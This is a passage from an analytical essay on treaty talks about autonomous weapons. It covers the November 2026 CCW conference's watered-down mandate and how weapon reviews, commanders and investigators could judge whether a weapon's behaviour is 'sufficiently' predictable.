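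The best argument against making human control a legal standard is that control is only a means to an end. Ship-defence guns would fail a rule that required a person to approve each shot, and sailors would die as a result, but a rule that required only "appropriate" control would not settle anything. Supporters of a standard reply that existing law was not written for machines that choose targets. Austria wants a common rule to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

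Russia's position supports Austria's worry. If every state decides for itself what human control involves, other states cannot tell from a promise to keep it which weapons they will face. Repeating the phrase "human control" in a treaty would not help much either. Human Rights Watch wants a lack of human control to be sufficient grounds for prohibition, which would give the phrase legal consequences. The treaty would then need the detailed limits even more, because governments would have to know what was prohibited.

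### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

Support for a treaty had grown before the CCW's review conference met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Forty-two states had declared the draft rules ready for negotiation in September 2025, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots used a looser test and counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

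Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the campaign for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate shrank over the last two days. He writes for a newsletter whose publisher favours a treaty, and he bases some of his account of the closed meetings on what delegates told him. A majority had backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the main parts of that proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the goal in the text on the screen was a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument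 with binding and non-binding elements.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., both terms were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The change of verb probably matters less than the attention it received suggests. Either version required consensus, so Russia or the United States could have blocked the result, and the two o'clock text had already left the instrument's legal force open. The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, since a state can now argue that a set of voluntary good practices would fulfil the mandate.

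The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. That is fair in one respect, because the group's previous mandate covered only the "elements" of an instrument and this one covers the instrument itself. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, where they could agree on stricter rules, but probably without the United States or Russia.

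### Who decides whether a prediction is good enough

A future protocol could adopt the ICRC's word and ban weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" predict, but the word has no obvious threshold. In the earlier calculation, a single-shot munition searching 10 square kilometres had an 8 per cent chance of hitting a civilian object. One government might accept that risk and another might not, and both could claim to be applying the rule.

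The first decision would come in a weapon review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The December draft would extend this duty to later changes that significantly affect how the weapon selects targets or what effects it has. For example, retraining its software on winter images would presumably require a new review.

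Reviewers have time, engineers and test results, but their judgement of a weapon depends on which tests they see. Software like Shaya's vehicle-recognition network would look predictable in tests on familiar terrain and unpredictable elsewhere. The ICRC therefore valued the July draft's call for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". In September one delegation was still asking the group to restore the word "realistic" to a clause on simulations.

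A government has more leverage before it buys a weapon than afterwards. The contract can require tests, along with a working timer, a recall link or a record of sensor data. If reviewers find any of these missing after the purchase, they can only reject the weapon or restrict its use.

Reviewers also can't know whether a school will have moved into a building beside the battlefield by the time of an attack, so the commander has to decide again, before activation, whether the prediction is good enough for that attack. A useful approval would therefore set conditions that define "sufficiently" in terms the commander could check. It might allow the munition only on types of ground where testers had tried it, and only with photographs less than half an hour old.

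An investigator or a court might look at the decision a third time, after a strike on a bus. They would have to judge it on what the commander could reasonably have known at the time, since a bad outcome does not prove a bad prediction. They would also need the weapon's settings, software version and sensor record. Without such records, investigators could not establish how the Kargu-2 had operated in Libya. Traceability, one of the four qualities dropped from the September report, would have been most useful at this stage.

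The reviewers, the commander and the investigators would usually all work for the same state. The December draft encourages governments to exchange their review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Türkiye recorded that each state conducts reviews under its own obligations, and that nothing in the September report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Armies have good reasons for this secrecy, because an enemy who learned where the software fails could exploit those failures. But the secrecy also means that outsiders would usually have to take a state's word that its predictions were sufficient.

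States could agree that a weapon's review must record where it was tested, how often it failed in each place, what else matched the target profile, and the conditions under which reviewers approved its use. They could keep these records secret until an incident. A shared limit on error rates would not be enough, because a weapon's error rate changes with its surroundings. States would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but each would have to record its reasons before a strike, so it could not tailor them to the outcome.
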